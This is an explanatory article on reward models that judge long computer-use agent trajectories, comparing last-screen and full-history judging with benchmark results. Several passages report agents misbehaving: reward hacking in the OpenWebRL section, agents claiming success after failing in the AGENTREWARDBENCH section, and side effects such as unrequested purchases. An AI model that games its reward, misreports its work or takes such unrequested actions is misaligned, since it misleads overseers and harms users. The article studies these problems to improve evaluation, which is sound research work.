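# Outcome reward models for long agent trajectories: judging from a few screens or from the full history

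## What an outcome reward model does and why long trajectories strain it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its ordinary interface. Given an instruction and a screenshot, it chooses an action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing, and receives a new screenshot. It repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Ordinary websites and office programs don't provide a score as video games do, so developers often give a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, and ask it whether the agent did the task. A model used this way is called an outcome reward model, or "the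 judge" for short.

In an invented example, an agent is told to buy a desk lamp with a discount code and have it delivered to the office, which takes it 40 steps. At step 22, the shop accepts the code. At step 31, the agent picks a faster delivery option, the page reloads, and the delivery address reverts without warning to the home address stored in the account. Only the screen right after that step shows the change. The agent continues and pays, and the last screen shows only "Thank you for your order". The attempt fails because the lamp goes to the wrong building.

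### Trajectories, policies and two kinds of reward model

A trajectory is the record of an attempt. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system that trains agents without human labels, represents it as the instruction (I) followed by pairs of screen and action, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on to the last step. The policy is the agent model being trained. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction, the current screen and the history.

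An outcome reward model maps the instruction and the trajectory to a single number, 0 for failure or 1 for success (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, 2026). A process reward model scores individual steps instead. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for both kinds of model, counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the attempt will succeed. A step's label can therefore differ from the outcome's. Entering the discount code, for example, was a correct step in a failed attempt. The benchmark deliberately includes such steps, along with bad steps from successful attempts.

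Success can also be defined in different ways. The human annotators of *CUARewardBench* asked whether the final state of the computer matched the instruction and whether the agent had caused unwanted changes that someone would have to repair. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. By their standard, reporting a price of $5.95 as $6 is acceptable, but adding a warranty that nobody asked for is not. Sending a lamp to the wrong address would count as a failure under both definitions.

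### Why not write a script?

For the lamp, a short program could look up the order in the shop's database and compare the address and discount with the instruction. The standard benchmarks rely on this kind of rule-based check. OSWorld, a widely used set of 369 desktop tasks, pairs each task with a script that inspects files or system settings after the agent has stopped. A script can also check facts that no screenshot shows. One *CUARewardBench* task asks the agent to compress an image to under 600 KB in the image editor GIMP. The file size never appears on screen, so a judge that reads only screenshots has no evidence of whether the image is small enough.

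Training needs far more tasks than a benchmark does, and developers now use models to generate them. In *ZeroGUI*, a vision-language model is shown a random starting screen and proposes tasks to do there. Each new task then needs its own check, with logic for every way an attempt might end. Yang and colleagues judged this logic too much work to write and debug by hand. They also thought it unnecessary to cover every possible ending, since a judge has to assess only the one that occurred. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on 1,024 generated tasks. If each script took an hour to write, that would be 128 eight-hour days of work, or less if similar tasks shared scripts. On a live website, the developer also usually has no access to the database.

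*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) points to work by Cao and colleagues that makes scripted checks easier to scale by turning recorded sessions into synthetic environments and reading the reward directly from the program's state. Whoever builds the software also has the answer, but the agent practises on a reconstruction instead of the original program. Li and colleagues also note that agents can learn to exploit scripts, and the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) calls pass-or-fail checks of the final state insufficient for open-ended tasks, where partial progress also matters. Still, where a good script exists, it is more precise than a judge, and researchers mostly use scripts to measure how often a judge is wrong.

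### How to measure a judge

A judge can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one, and three metrics measure these errors. Precision is the share of trajectories judged successful that actually succeeded. Recall is the share of successful trajectories that the judge calls successful. The false-positive rate is the share of failed trajectories that the judge calls successful.

*CUARewardBench* contains 139 successful and 133 failed trajectories. The open model GLM-4.5V, with the prompt from *ZeroGUI*, passed 129 of the successes and 39 of the failures. Its recall was 93%, its false-positive rate 29%, and its precision 77% (129 out of 168).

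Of the three, precision transfers least well from the benchmark to other policies, because it depends on how often the policy succeeds. In *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent completed 11.3% of its test tasks before training. Suppose a policy succeeds once in ten attempts and the judge keeps the recall and false-positive rate it had on the benchmark. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would pass 93 of the 100 successes and about 264 of the 900 failures, so its precision would drop to 26%.

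### From verdict to training signal

In most of this work the verdict reaches the policy through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their DeepSeekMath paper. Older methods train an additional network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. The policy makes a group of attempts, the judge gives each a reward R of 0 or 1, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" A for each attempt:

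A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows that with 0/1 rewards, an attempt's advantage depends only on whether it succeeded and on q, the share of successes in the group. A success receives √((1−q)/q) and a failure −√(q/(1−q)). Li and colleagues used groups of four. If one attempt in four succeeds, it receives +1.73 and each failure receives −0.58. If three succeed, each success receives +0.58 and the failure −1.73, so the rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

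GRPO was first used on single written answers, where one reward per answer is natural. An agent's attempt has a separate output for each step, and Yang and colleagues give every step the advantage of the whole attempt. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the same set-up, with one advantage applied to every token (a word fragment, the unit these models read and write). If the judge passes the lamp purchase and fails the three other attempts in its group, all 40 steps of the purchase receive an advantage of +1.73, including step 31.

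*PBSD* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, calls the final outcome a weak and noisy signal for any individual turn, because some turns contribute far more than others. Length makes this worse. Many training systems store every turn as a separate row of data, so the verdict on a longer attempt counts for more. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the same model, on the same task, succeeded once in 14 turns and failed once in 50. Each attempt has a single outcome, but the failure fills 50 rows and the success 14.

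The alternative, process supervision, gives each intermediate step its own reward, and the advantage at any point is the sum of the normalised rewards that follow (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). This requires a model that can score steps reliably, which is harder to build. An outcome reward model gives the policy only one bit of feedback on a 40-step attempt.

### What a screenshot costs

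To get that bit right, the judge needs the relevant evidence in its input, but screenshots use many tokens. A vision-language model converts each image into tokens, and its context window limits how many fit into one prompt. Qwen2.5-VL, a common choice for judges, cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of four into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). At that rate, a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the size in the desktop experiments of *ZeroGUI*, takes about 2,600 tokens. The newer Qwen3-VL covers 32 by 32 pixels per token, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), so it needs about a quarter fewer.

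| Model and screen size | Tokens per screen | Tokens for 50 screens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 1920 × 1080 | about 2,600 | about 130,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 640 × 360 | about 300 | about 15,000 |
| Qwen3-VL, 1920 × 1080 | about 2,000 | about 100,000 |

Fifty steps is a realistic length for a trajectory. Li and colleagues stop attempts at 50 steps, and Rosset and colleagues report trajectories ranging from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for longer workflows. Sun and colleagues give Qwen2.5-VL's context length as 32,000 tokens, enough for about 12 full-size screens.

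Shrinking the screens to 640 by 360 pixels makes fifty fit easily, but it cuts each side to a third of its length, so a letter 15 pixels tall comes out at 5. The reward model could then miss a change as small as a reverted address line. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* that this kind of downsampling can hide the details that decide the outcome, since correctness often depends on a small text edit or a dialog box that appears briefly.

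Newer models can fit more of the history. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a context window of 256,000 tokens, which holds well over a hundred full-size screens. That is enough for a 50-step attempt, but a 200-step workflow would still overflow it. Compute also remains a constraint. For 1,024 tasks with four attempts each and 50 full-size screens per attempt, the judge would process roughly 400 million image tokens in a single pass. Querying the judge several times per attempt and taking a vote, as Yang and colleagues do, would multiply that total.

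### Too little context or too much noise

Even if the full trajectory fits in the judge's context, the judge should not necessarily receive all of it. Li and colleagues describe two bad extremes. Few-screen judging, which they call sparse sampling, gives the judge a small fixed part of the trajectory, usually the last screen or two, and loses context. Full-history judging puts every screen into one prompt, which gives a low signal-to-noise ratio on long tasks. They propose picking out and checking a few necessary intermediate states instead. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe the same problem in a different system: with too many screenshots, the model has to search for the relevant evidence, but the last few screenshots may not include it.

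In *OS-Themis*, Li and colleagues list *ZeroGUI* as an example of few-screen judging and test it with the final two screens. The *ZeroGUI* paper, however, gives the judge all the screenshots, on the grounds that some tasks can be judged only by comparing the screens before and after an action. The *ZeroGUI* results in *OS-Themis* are therefore for a two-screen version of the judge.

A judge that sees only the last two screens of the lamp purchase sees a payment page and a thank-you message, neither of which shows the discount or the address. Those screens would have looked the same if the address had stayed correct, so no model, however capable, could use them to tell the good attempt from the bad one. Sun and colleagues make the same point with a flight to London, where a message that the booking succeeded does not confirm that the agent chose the right date.

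The full history contains the evidence, but the judge may overlook it. The 40 steps produce 41 screens, or about 108,000 tokens at full size on Qwen2.5-VL, and an address line of 560 by 28 pixels would fill 20 of those tokens. The judge may also read the line correctly and still return the wrong verdict, because nearly everything else in the record suggests success: the right lamp is in the basket, the shop accepted the code and the payment went through. Li and colleagues call this second error evidence dilution, meaning that many correct but unimportant steps outweigh the one that decided the outcome.

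Judging from a few screens and judging from the full history fail for different reasons. When screens are left out, the judge loses the information in them, and a better model cannot recover it. With the full history, the problems are noise and dilution, which are weaknesses in how a particular model handles long input, so their size has to be measured and can differ between judges.

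## Judging from the last few screens, or one screen at a time

Judging from a few screens began because the models of 2024 handled long inputs poorly. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge the instruction, a text list of the agent's actions and only the last screenshot. Their preliminary experiments had suggested that information about earlier screens did not improve the verdicts, which they attributed to the models' trouble with long contexts. Some later developers have kept this format, while others have added a few more screens from the end of the attempt or shown the judge every screen, one at a time.

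### The last screen and a list of actions

Pan and colleagues built two versions of their judge. In one, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's main vision-language model, read the screenshot and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the other, a smaller model described the screenshot in words, and a text-only model judged from that description. They trained the describing model on 1,263 screenshots and did not show it the task instruction, because when they did, it tended to describe things that the task called for but the screen did not contain. However, a description written without the instruction may leave out the one detail that matters for the verdict, such as an address line.

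On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, the better version agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 82.1% of attempts. On 120 Android tasks, the best agreement with human judgments was 92.9%. The agent succeeded on only about 15% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that called every attempt a failure would have agreed with the scripts more often, about 85% of the time. The verdicts still carried some information. When Pan and colleagues used them in Reflexion, a method in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, the agent's success rate on WebArena rose by up to 29% in relative terms.

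Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, took the same format into reinforcement learning, with the page's HTML code in place of a screenshot. HTML documents are long and the model's context was limited, so they kept only the code of the final page, along with the instruction and the past actions. Their judge is a language model with 8 billion parameters. It compares the probabilities of two possible answers:

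R = 1 if P(YES | instruction, actions, final page) > P(NO | instruction, actions, final page), and 0 otherwise

WebRL trained its judge on recorded attempts that scripts had labelled. The judge was right on 80.8% of attempts at the test tasks of WebArena-Lite, a human-verified subset of WebArena, and on 79.4% of 100 attempts labelled by hand. GPT-4-Turbo reached 71.9% and 71.2% with the same input, so the gap of eight or nine points must come from the judge model and its training. It is unclear how many of the remaining errors, about 20%, come from evidence missing from the final page. WebArena tasks are also not a hard test of this input format, since their reference solutions average about ten steps. The judge was good enough to use in training. A Llama 3.1 agent with 8 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test tasks after imitating human demonstrations, and 42.4% with the full WebRL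 method.

### A few more screens from the end

The judge can also be shown the last K screens instead of one. Li and colleagues tested this format with K set to 2. The right K depends on where the decisive step happened, which the developer does not know in advance. In the lamp purchase, the address reverts at step 31 of 40, and the screen that shows it is the tenth from the end, so K would have to be at least 10. To include the screen on which the shop accepted the discount code, K would have to be 19, which is nearly half of the recording.

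*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this format. It trains a web agent on live websites with a judge that reads the instruction, the agent's final answer, the most recent screenshots and a text history of the whole attempt. After each action in the history, the software adds a short message based on comparing the page's structure before and after, for example that a new tab opened, that a scroll failed or that the text in a field differs from what the agent typed. These messages give the judge some evidence of how the website responded at every step, and each takes a small fraction of the tokens a screenshot would. They would help with the lamp only if one mentioned the address, and they could easily leave out a change that a reload made to a field the agent never touched.

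The attempts in this project were also fairly short, so a few recent screenshots could cover a good part of one. Yang and colleagues capped attempts at 15 steps in the first stage of training and 30 in the second, and the average length fell from 14 steps to about 9 as the agent improved.

As in WebRL, the choice of judge model mattered a great deal when the input was held fixed. The trained agent averaged 68.4% on three web benchmarks with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 68.3% with an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. With the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, training rewards climbed higher but success in evaluation was much lower. The agent had learned to get passing verdicts without doing the tasks, which is known as reward hacking.

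### One screen at a time

In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to operate Android phones, using an extended version of Pan and colleagues' judge. The judge was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a few example attempts and human verdicts in its prompt. It decided whether the current screen showed that the agent had completed the task. The attempt ended with a reward of 1 if it did, or 0 if the agent reached the step limit first.

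Li and colleagues later applied this procedure to finished recordings. The judge reads the screens in order, answers after each one whether the goal has been met, and stops at the first yes. They count this as using the whole trajectory because the judge may read every screen, but no single query contains all of them.

Bai and colleagues report an average error rate of 2.8% against human judgement. For each of several agents, they compared the share of attempts that the judge passed with the share that people passed, and the two differed by less than 3 percentage points in almost every case. The judge could be wrong on more than 2.8% of individual attempts, because opposite errors cancel out in this comparison. For example, if 50 of 100 attempts succeed, and the judge passes 45 of those and 5 of the failures, both rates are 50% even though ten verdicts are wrong.

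The agreement is still close, and the tasks largely explain why. They were short errands, such as "Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken, and select the first entry" or finding out what is on a restaurant's menu. Each ends on a page that shows whether the agent succeeded. The final screen also reveals typical mistakes, such as looking up a laptop on costco.com instead of ebay.com. Agreement was better on the shopping tasks, whose instructions vary little in wording, than on the general ones, where free-form phrasing left more room for ambiguity.

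### How false positives add up

Longer tasks expose a weakness in the stopping rule. One mistaken yes, on any screen, is enough to pass a failed attempt, so every additional screen is another chance for an error. Suppose the judge wrongly calls an unfinished screen finished with probability ε, and that errors on different screens are independent. The probability of at least one mistaken yes over n screens is

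1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a judge mistakes 2% of unfinished screens for finished ones, and one such mistake is enough to pass an attempt, it would pass about 64% of failed 50-screen attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

| Screens checked | False-positive rate at 0.5% error per screen | False-positive rate at 2% error per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% |
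| 100 | 39% | 87% |

To keep the false-positive rate at 5% over 50 screens, the error per screen would have to be about 0.1%.

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. Successive screens often look almost the same, and a judge that misreads a page once will probably misread it again after a small scroll. If the errors were perfectly correlated, so that the judge got either every screen of an attempt wrong or none, the false-positive rate would stay at 2% however long the attempt was. The actual rate is usually between this and the rate for independent errors. If 50 screens consist of ten groups of near-identical ones, and the judge in effect makes one decision per group, the rate is 18%, the same as for ten independent screens. But correlation also concentrates the mistakes on particular pages, so an agent that reaches such a page again is likely to be wrongly passed again.

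Li and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, although they did not measure the error per screen. The precision and recall they report imply that the procedure passed more than half of the failed attempts when the judge was the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. With GPT-5 as the judge, it passed only about 1% of the failures, but also fewer than 10% of the successes. A strict judge avoids accumulating false passes because it rarely passes any screen. On many tasks it also rejects successful attempts, because no single screen shows that every requirement has been met.

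### What disappears from view

The lamp purchase contains several kinds of evidence, and the formats lose different ones. One kind is a confirmation that appears only briefly. At step 22 the shop displays a message that it has accepted the discount code, and the message is gone on the next page. A list of actions records that the agent typed the code and clicked "Apply", but it would record the same actions if the shop had rejected the code. A judge that views one screen at a time sees the message, but that screen does not show a completed purchase, so the judge answers no and carries nothing forward to the next query.

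The address was set on an earlier page and is even harder to recover. The website, not the agent, changed it, so the change does not appear in the list of actions. Some judges also receive the agent's written reasoning, which can mislead them. If the agent noted at step 25 that the lamp was going to the office, the note was true when the agent wrote it but false by the end. A judge working screen by screen is shown the home address, but it can only output "finished" or "not finished". It outputs "not finished", as it would for any ordinary screen halfway through, so the verdict does not show that something has gone wrong.

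The last few screens may not show side effects. If the agent had also signed the user up for a paid membership at step 15, the thank-you page would look the same, and the payment page before it might too. The list of actions helps here because it includes the click. Judges that read only screenshots would miss the membership unless it appeared in one of the screenshots they read.

A judge that reads one screen at a time can also miss the agent or the website undoing earlier work. Just before step 31, the checkout page might show the right lamp, the reduced price and the office address together. A lenient judge could call the task finished there and never read the screen on which the address reverts. In DigiRL, the verdict also ended the attempt, so the agent could not spoil a correct result, but it could collect the reward for an order it had not yet paid for. The last screen is the better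 guide when the damage remains visible, as it would if the agent emptied the basket at the end.

### When the last screen is enough

The last screen and the instruction are enough to judge an attempt when no failed attempt could end on the same screen as a successful one. This holds when success depends only on what is visible at the end, such as whether a certain product page is open, a setting is switched on, or a document shows the right heading. The number of steps does not matter, since the last screen can prove success after 100 steps or leave the outcome unclear after three.

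Where the condition fails, the judge's error rate can't fall below some minimum. Suppose 100 purchases all end on the same thank-you page and 80 of the lamps are going to the right address. A judge that reads only this page has to give all 100 the same verdict. If it passes them, it makes 20 mistakes, and if it rejects them, it makes 80. Even a judge that reads the page perfectly therefore gets at least 20% of these verdicts wrong, unless the list of actions distinguishes the good purchases from the bad ones.

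Sometimes the agent can avoid this problem. If it opened the order details before stopping, and that page listed the lamp, the discount and the delivery address, the last screen would be enough to check all three. It still wouldn't show whether the agent had bought a membership along the way.

### A test against human experts

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of last-screen judges. It collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, working on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the trajectories and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating itself. On a subset that two people labelled, they agreed about success in 89.3% of cases, which gives an idea of how well any judge could do.

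Lù and colleagues then compared twelve judges. Eleven read the agent's actions and reasoning at every step, plus the final page. Some received that page as a screenshot or a written description of a screenshot, and others as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements like those screen readers use. The twelfth read a summary of the changes across all pages and had the lowest precision.

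No judge reached 70% precision. The most precise, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. Experts judged about 27% of the test attempts successful, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 13% for this judge. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would drop to about 41% for a policy that succeeds once in ten attempts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should make fewer reading mistakes.

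One comparison suggests that the final page contributed surprisingly little. Lù and colleagues ran the smaller GPT-4o mini with and without it:

| Final page given to GPT-4o mini | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

When the judge was given only the agent's own account, with no view of the page, its precision was less than four points lower than with the screenshot. The judge evidently based much of its verdict on what the agent wrote about itself. Lù and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o's mistakes. In one attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user had asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item of the first row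 and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

The judge also made mistakes when it had the evidence it needed. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box put it in the basket and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, although the list of actions contained no purchase. More screenshots might not have helped, since the judge had missed what that list already showed.

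The judges were close to useless at detecting side effects, with a best precision of 14.1%. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree caught 92% of the attempts that the experts had marked as having side effects, but only 7.7% of its warnings were correct. Calculating from the detailed results, side effects occurred in about 6.5% of all test attempts, so flagging attempts at random would have been almost as precise as this judge.

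Two of the five benchmarks offer a rough check on the idea that final pages suffice for simple tasks. WorkArena consists of basic tasks in a business software package, and WorkArena++ combines several such tasks into one. GPT-4o's recall as a judge fell from 94.6% on WorkArena to 55.8% on WorkArena++, where it rejected almost half of the successful attempts. One plausible reason is that the final page shows only the last part of a compound task and the judge did not assume the earlier parts were done, though the compound tasks are also harder to judge in other ways. Precision also fell, from 94.6% to 63.0%, but precision rises with the success rate, and agents succeeded far more often on the basic tasks. The false-positive rates were about equal, at 2 of 27 failed attempts on WorkArena and 17 of 296 on WorkArena++.

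Lù and colleagues tested the benchmarks' own scripts the same way. The scripts had a precision of 83.8%, well above any judge's, but a recall of only 55.9%. Many of them require an exact match. When an agent was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, it replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the script marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the name. GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena was therefore 25.6% according to the scripts, compared with 42.3% according to the experts.

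This also affects the earlier accuracy figures, because Pan and colleagues scored their judge against WebArena's scripts. Some of the disagreements they counted as the judge's errors were probably the scripts' errors. The WebRL judge's accuracy is less doubtful because it was about the same when measured against manual labels.

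## Judging from the full history

A developer who gives the judge every screen still has to decide whether to include the agent's actions and comments, and what the judge must write before giving a verdict.

### Describing every screen before the verdict

For *ZeroGUI*, Yang and colleagues used a general-purpose model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, without further training. It receives the instruction and all the screenshots in order, but neither a list of actions nor the agent's own comments. The prompt sets out a fixed procedure:

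1. Describe what the screens should look like if the agent succeeds.
2. Go through the screenshots one by one, noting what the agent did and what changed.
3. Explain whether the final state meets every demand in the instruction.
4. Give a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The verdict depends on the final state, so an attempt that reaches the goal and then undoes it scores 0. Missing evidence also counts against the agent. In the prompt's worked example, an agent must back up the emails in a folder to Google Drive. Eight screenshots show it selecting two emails and opening a save dialog, but none shows it saving them, so the sample answer is 0.

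This procedure makes the judge describe the page where the lamp's address reverts. An accurate description, such as "the agent chose faster delivery and the page reloaded", may still leave out the address. The first step lowers that risk because the judge has already noted the office address as a requirement. But the prompt doesn't mention side effects, so if the agent had also bought an unwanted membership, a judge could describe the purchase and still pass the attempt.

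*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same judge model but gives it more text. Its agent consists of a planner, an actor that carries out the plan and a memory manager, and training updates only the planner. The judge reads the plans, the screenshots and the final answer, then gives a score of 1, 3 or 5 for correctness, coherent reasoning and efficiency. It needs the final answer whenever the task is to find information. Showing it the plans is riskier, because the model being trained writes them and part of the score depends on how coherent they seem. With a 7-billion-parameter planner, average success on nine groups of web tasks rose from 27.4% to 35.1% after training. The reward was therefore informative, but the gain doesn't show whether the plans helped or misled the judge.

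### A smaller model trained to judge

Sun and colleagues trained a judge for *SEAgent* instead of relying on a prompt alone. The judge, called the World State Model, is built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Given a sequence of screenshots, it writes a short caption for each one, explains its reasoning and fills in a structured record. The record contains the verdict, any redundant steps, the first step that went wrong and what the agent should have done there.

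Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write the training answers. They had it judge attempts at 43 OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser and kept 860 attempts for which its verdict matched the result of OSWorld's script. The scripts check only the outcome, so this filter could not detect a wrong caption or a first error marked in the wrong place. They also trained the judge on 1,000 pairs of screenshots from before and after an action, each with a description of the difference. Adding these pairs raised the judge's precision on OSWorld attempts from 71.1% to 73.9%.

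The World State Model did less well in an independent test on *CUARewardBench*, where it passed only 28 of the 139 successful attempts and wrongly passed 12 of the 133 failed ones. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 59.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same prompt. *CUARewardBench* attributes this to the narrow training data, which covered a single application.

The Chrome results suggest a second reason. The reported figures imply that the World State Model passed 8 of 16 successes and 1 of 14 failures, while the untrained model passed 12 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Both got 21 of the 30 verdicts right. Training made the judge stricter but no more accurate, even on the application it was trained on, though 30 attempts are too few to be sure.

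### Mistakes on short recordings

*CUARewardBench* takes its 272 recordings from OSWorld tasks in ten software categories, attempted by seven agents. It excludes tasks that no agent solved and tasks that at least eight of the ten agent configurations solved, leaving tasks of moderate difficulty. It also excludes recordings of 25 steps or more, to keep the human labelling affordable.

The benchmark tests general models with both of the prompts described above:

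| Judge | Accuracy with the *ZeroGUI* prompt | Accuracy with the World State Model prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.0% | 76.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 82.0% | 80.1% |

Changing the judge model changed accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Changing the prompt affected accuracy much less, but it changed the kind of mistake the judge made. With the *ZeroGUI* prompt, GLM-4.5V rejected 10 successful attempts and accepted 39 failed ones. With the World State Model prompt, it rejected 32 successful attempts and accepted 22 failed ones. The second prompt is stricter. Under it, the judge must count missing confirmation screens and skipped inputs as errors and look for redundant steps and a first mistake, which gives it more reasons to reject an attempt.

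*CUARewardBench* also sorts 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes with the stricter prompt, almost all that it made, by cause:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35.8% | The judge saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself into the opposite verdict |
| Visual understanding | 30.2% | The agent left the last few characters of a line without strike-through, and the judge missed it |
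| Understanding actions | 17.0% | The agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, and the judge thought it had not |
| Missing knowledge | 15.1% | The agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the judge did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these |
| Evidence not on screen | 1.9% | The size of a compressed image never appeared |

All of these mistakes happened in recordings of fewer than 25 steps, so they can occur without a long history. Some have little to do with the amount of input. A judge that lacks the knowledge to distinguish two Ubuntu settings would probably make the same mistake if given only two screenshots.

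The benchmark cannot show whether such mistakes become more common after 50 or 100 steps. At least four things could make them more common or otherwise lower the signal-to-noise ratio: smaller images, weaker retrieval from long inputs, diluted evidence and misleading statements by the agent.

### Smaller images

A developer has to roughly halve the width and height of each screen to fit the 51 screens of a 50-step attempt into Qwen2.5-VL's 32,000-token context. For a 24-step attempt, cutting each side by about 30% is enough.

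Shrinking the screenshots certainly removes detail, but its effect on verdicts is not well documented. The missed strike-through is the kind of mistake that shrinking would cause, but models also misread full-size screenshots. *ZeroGUI*, *SEAgent* and *CUARewardBench* vary the model, the prompt or the number of screens, but not the size of the images. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show one judge the same recordings at several resolutions. If shrinking is the main problem, a longer context window would fix it.

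### Weaker retrieval from long inputs

A model may also use information less reliably when given more material, even if every screen is legible. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL judged worse with all the screens than with only the last one, whereas GPT-4o judged better. They suspect, but did not test, that Qwen2.5-VL saw too few long sequences of high-resolution screenshots in its original training and was close to its context limit. The 72-billion-parameter version got 76.5% of its verdicts right on *CUARewardBench* with every screen, so seeing them all doesn't by itself make the model fail.

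Text-only agents let researchers study the effect of length without the problem of image size. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent calls software tools and reads their text output. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task, and the judge has to pick the better one, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Many of the worse trajectories are hard to spot. Some are copies of good ones that differ only in a few of the agent's statements, with the same tool calls and results. Other language models labeled the pairs, and people checked 291 of them, with substantial agreement between the two annotators.

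The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right on 70.0% of comparisons, averaged over the benchmark's seven categories. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for language models that read both trajectories in one prompt, which roughly doubles the input, and more gradual for reward models that score one trajectory at a time.

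Grouping the pairs by number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | Language models comparing two trajectories | Reward models scoring one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Here the language models do better on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, and length is a bigger problem for the reward models. The length groups also contain different tasks. Tasks in which none of the available tools fits the request average only 2.2 turns, so they are concentrated among the short trajectories, and judges found them fairly hard for reasons unrelated to length.

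The collapse above 32,000 tokens is probably based on very few pairs. The longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, and the average is below 6,600 in every category, so a pair can pass the threshold only if the two lengths are added together and at least one trajectory is far longer than average. The result is a reason for caution about long inputs, but not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy falls.

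Wang and colleagues also cite LongRM, a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, in which many reward models got substantially worse as their inputs grew. Wang and colleagues object that such studies often lengthen the input artificially, which misses how steps in an agent's work depend on one another. But artificial lengthening can keep the question the same while adding material, which makes it easier to attribute a drop in accuracy to length.

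### Evidence dilution

A judge can find the decisive step and still give it too little weight. The closest evidence comes from the safety tasks in Plan-RewardBench, where one unsafe response should decide the comparison. Wang and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a long trajectory if the earlier turns had been helpful and harmless.

In one of their test cases, a user spends more than 30 messages getting help with checklists and a faulty dashboard at what appears to be a hospital. The user then asks for a script to get around a badge check on the tablets there, without formal approval. The judge has to compare two responses to this last request. The shared history before it is mostly constructive and irrelevant to which response is better.

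Weaker judges tended to make a related mistake when the user changed the request partway through. They rewarded the agent for completing the original plan, although its work no longer matched what the user wanted. In the lamp purchase, a judge would make a similar mistake if it gave too little weight to the office address disappearing after it had been entered correctly.

These observations are consistent with evidence dilution but do not measure it. The safety category has only 51 pairs, and the judges' accuracy in it ranged from 41% to 85%. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern but do not report how it changes with the number of harmless turns. One could test for dilution directly by adding correct but unimportant steps to a failed attempt and checking whether the judge becomes more likely to pass it.

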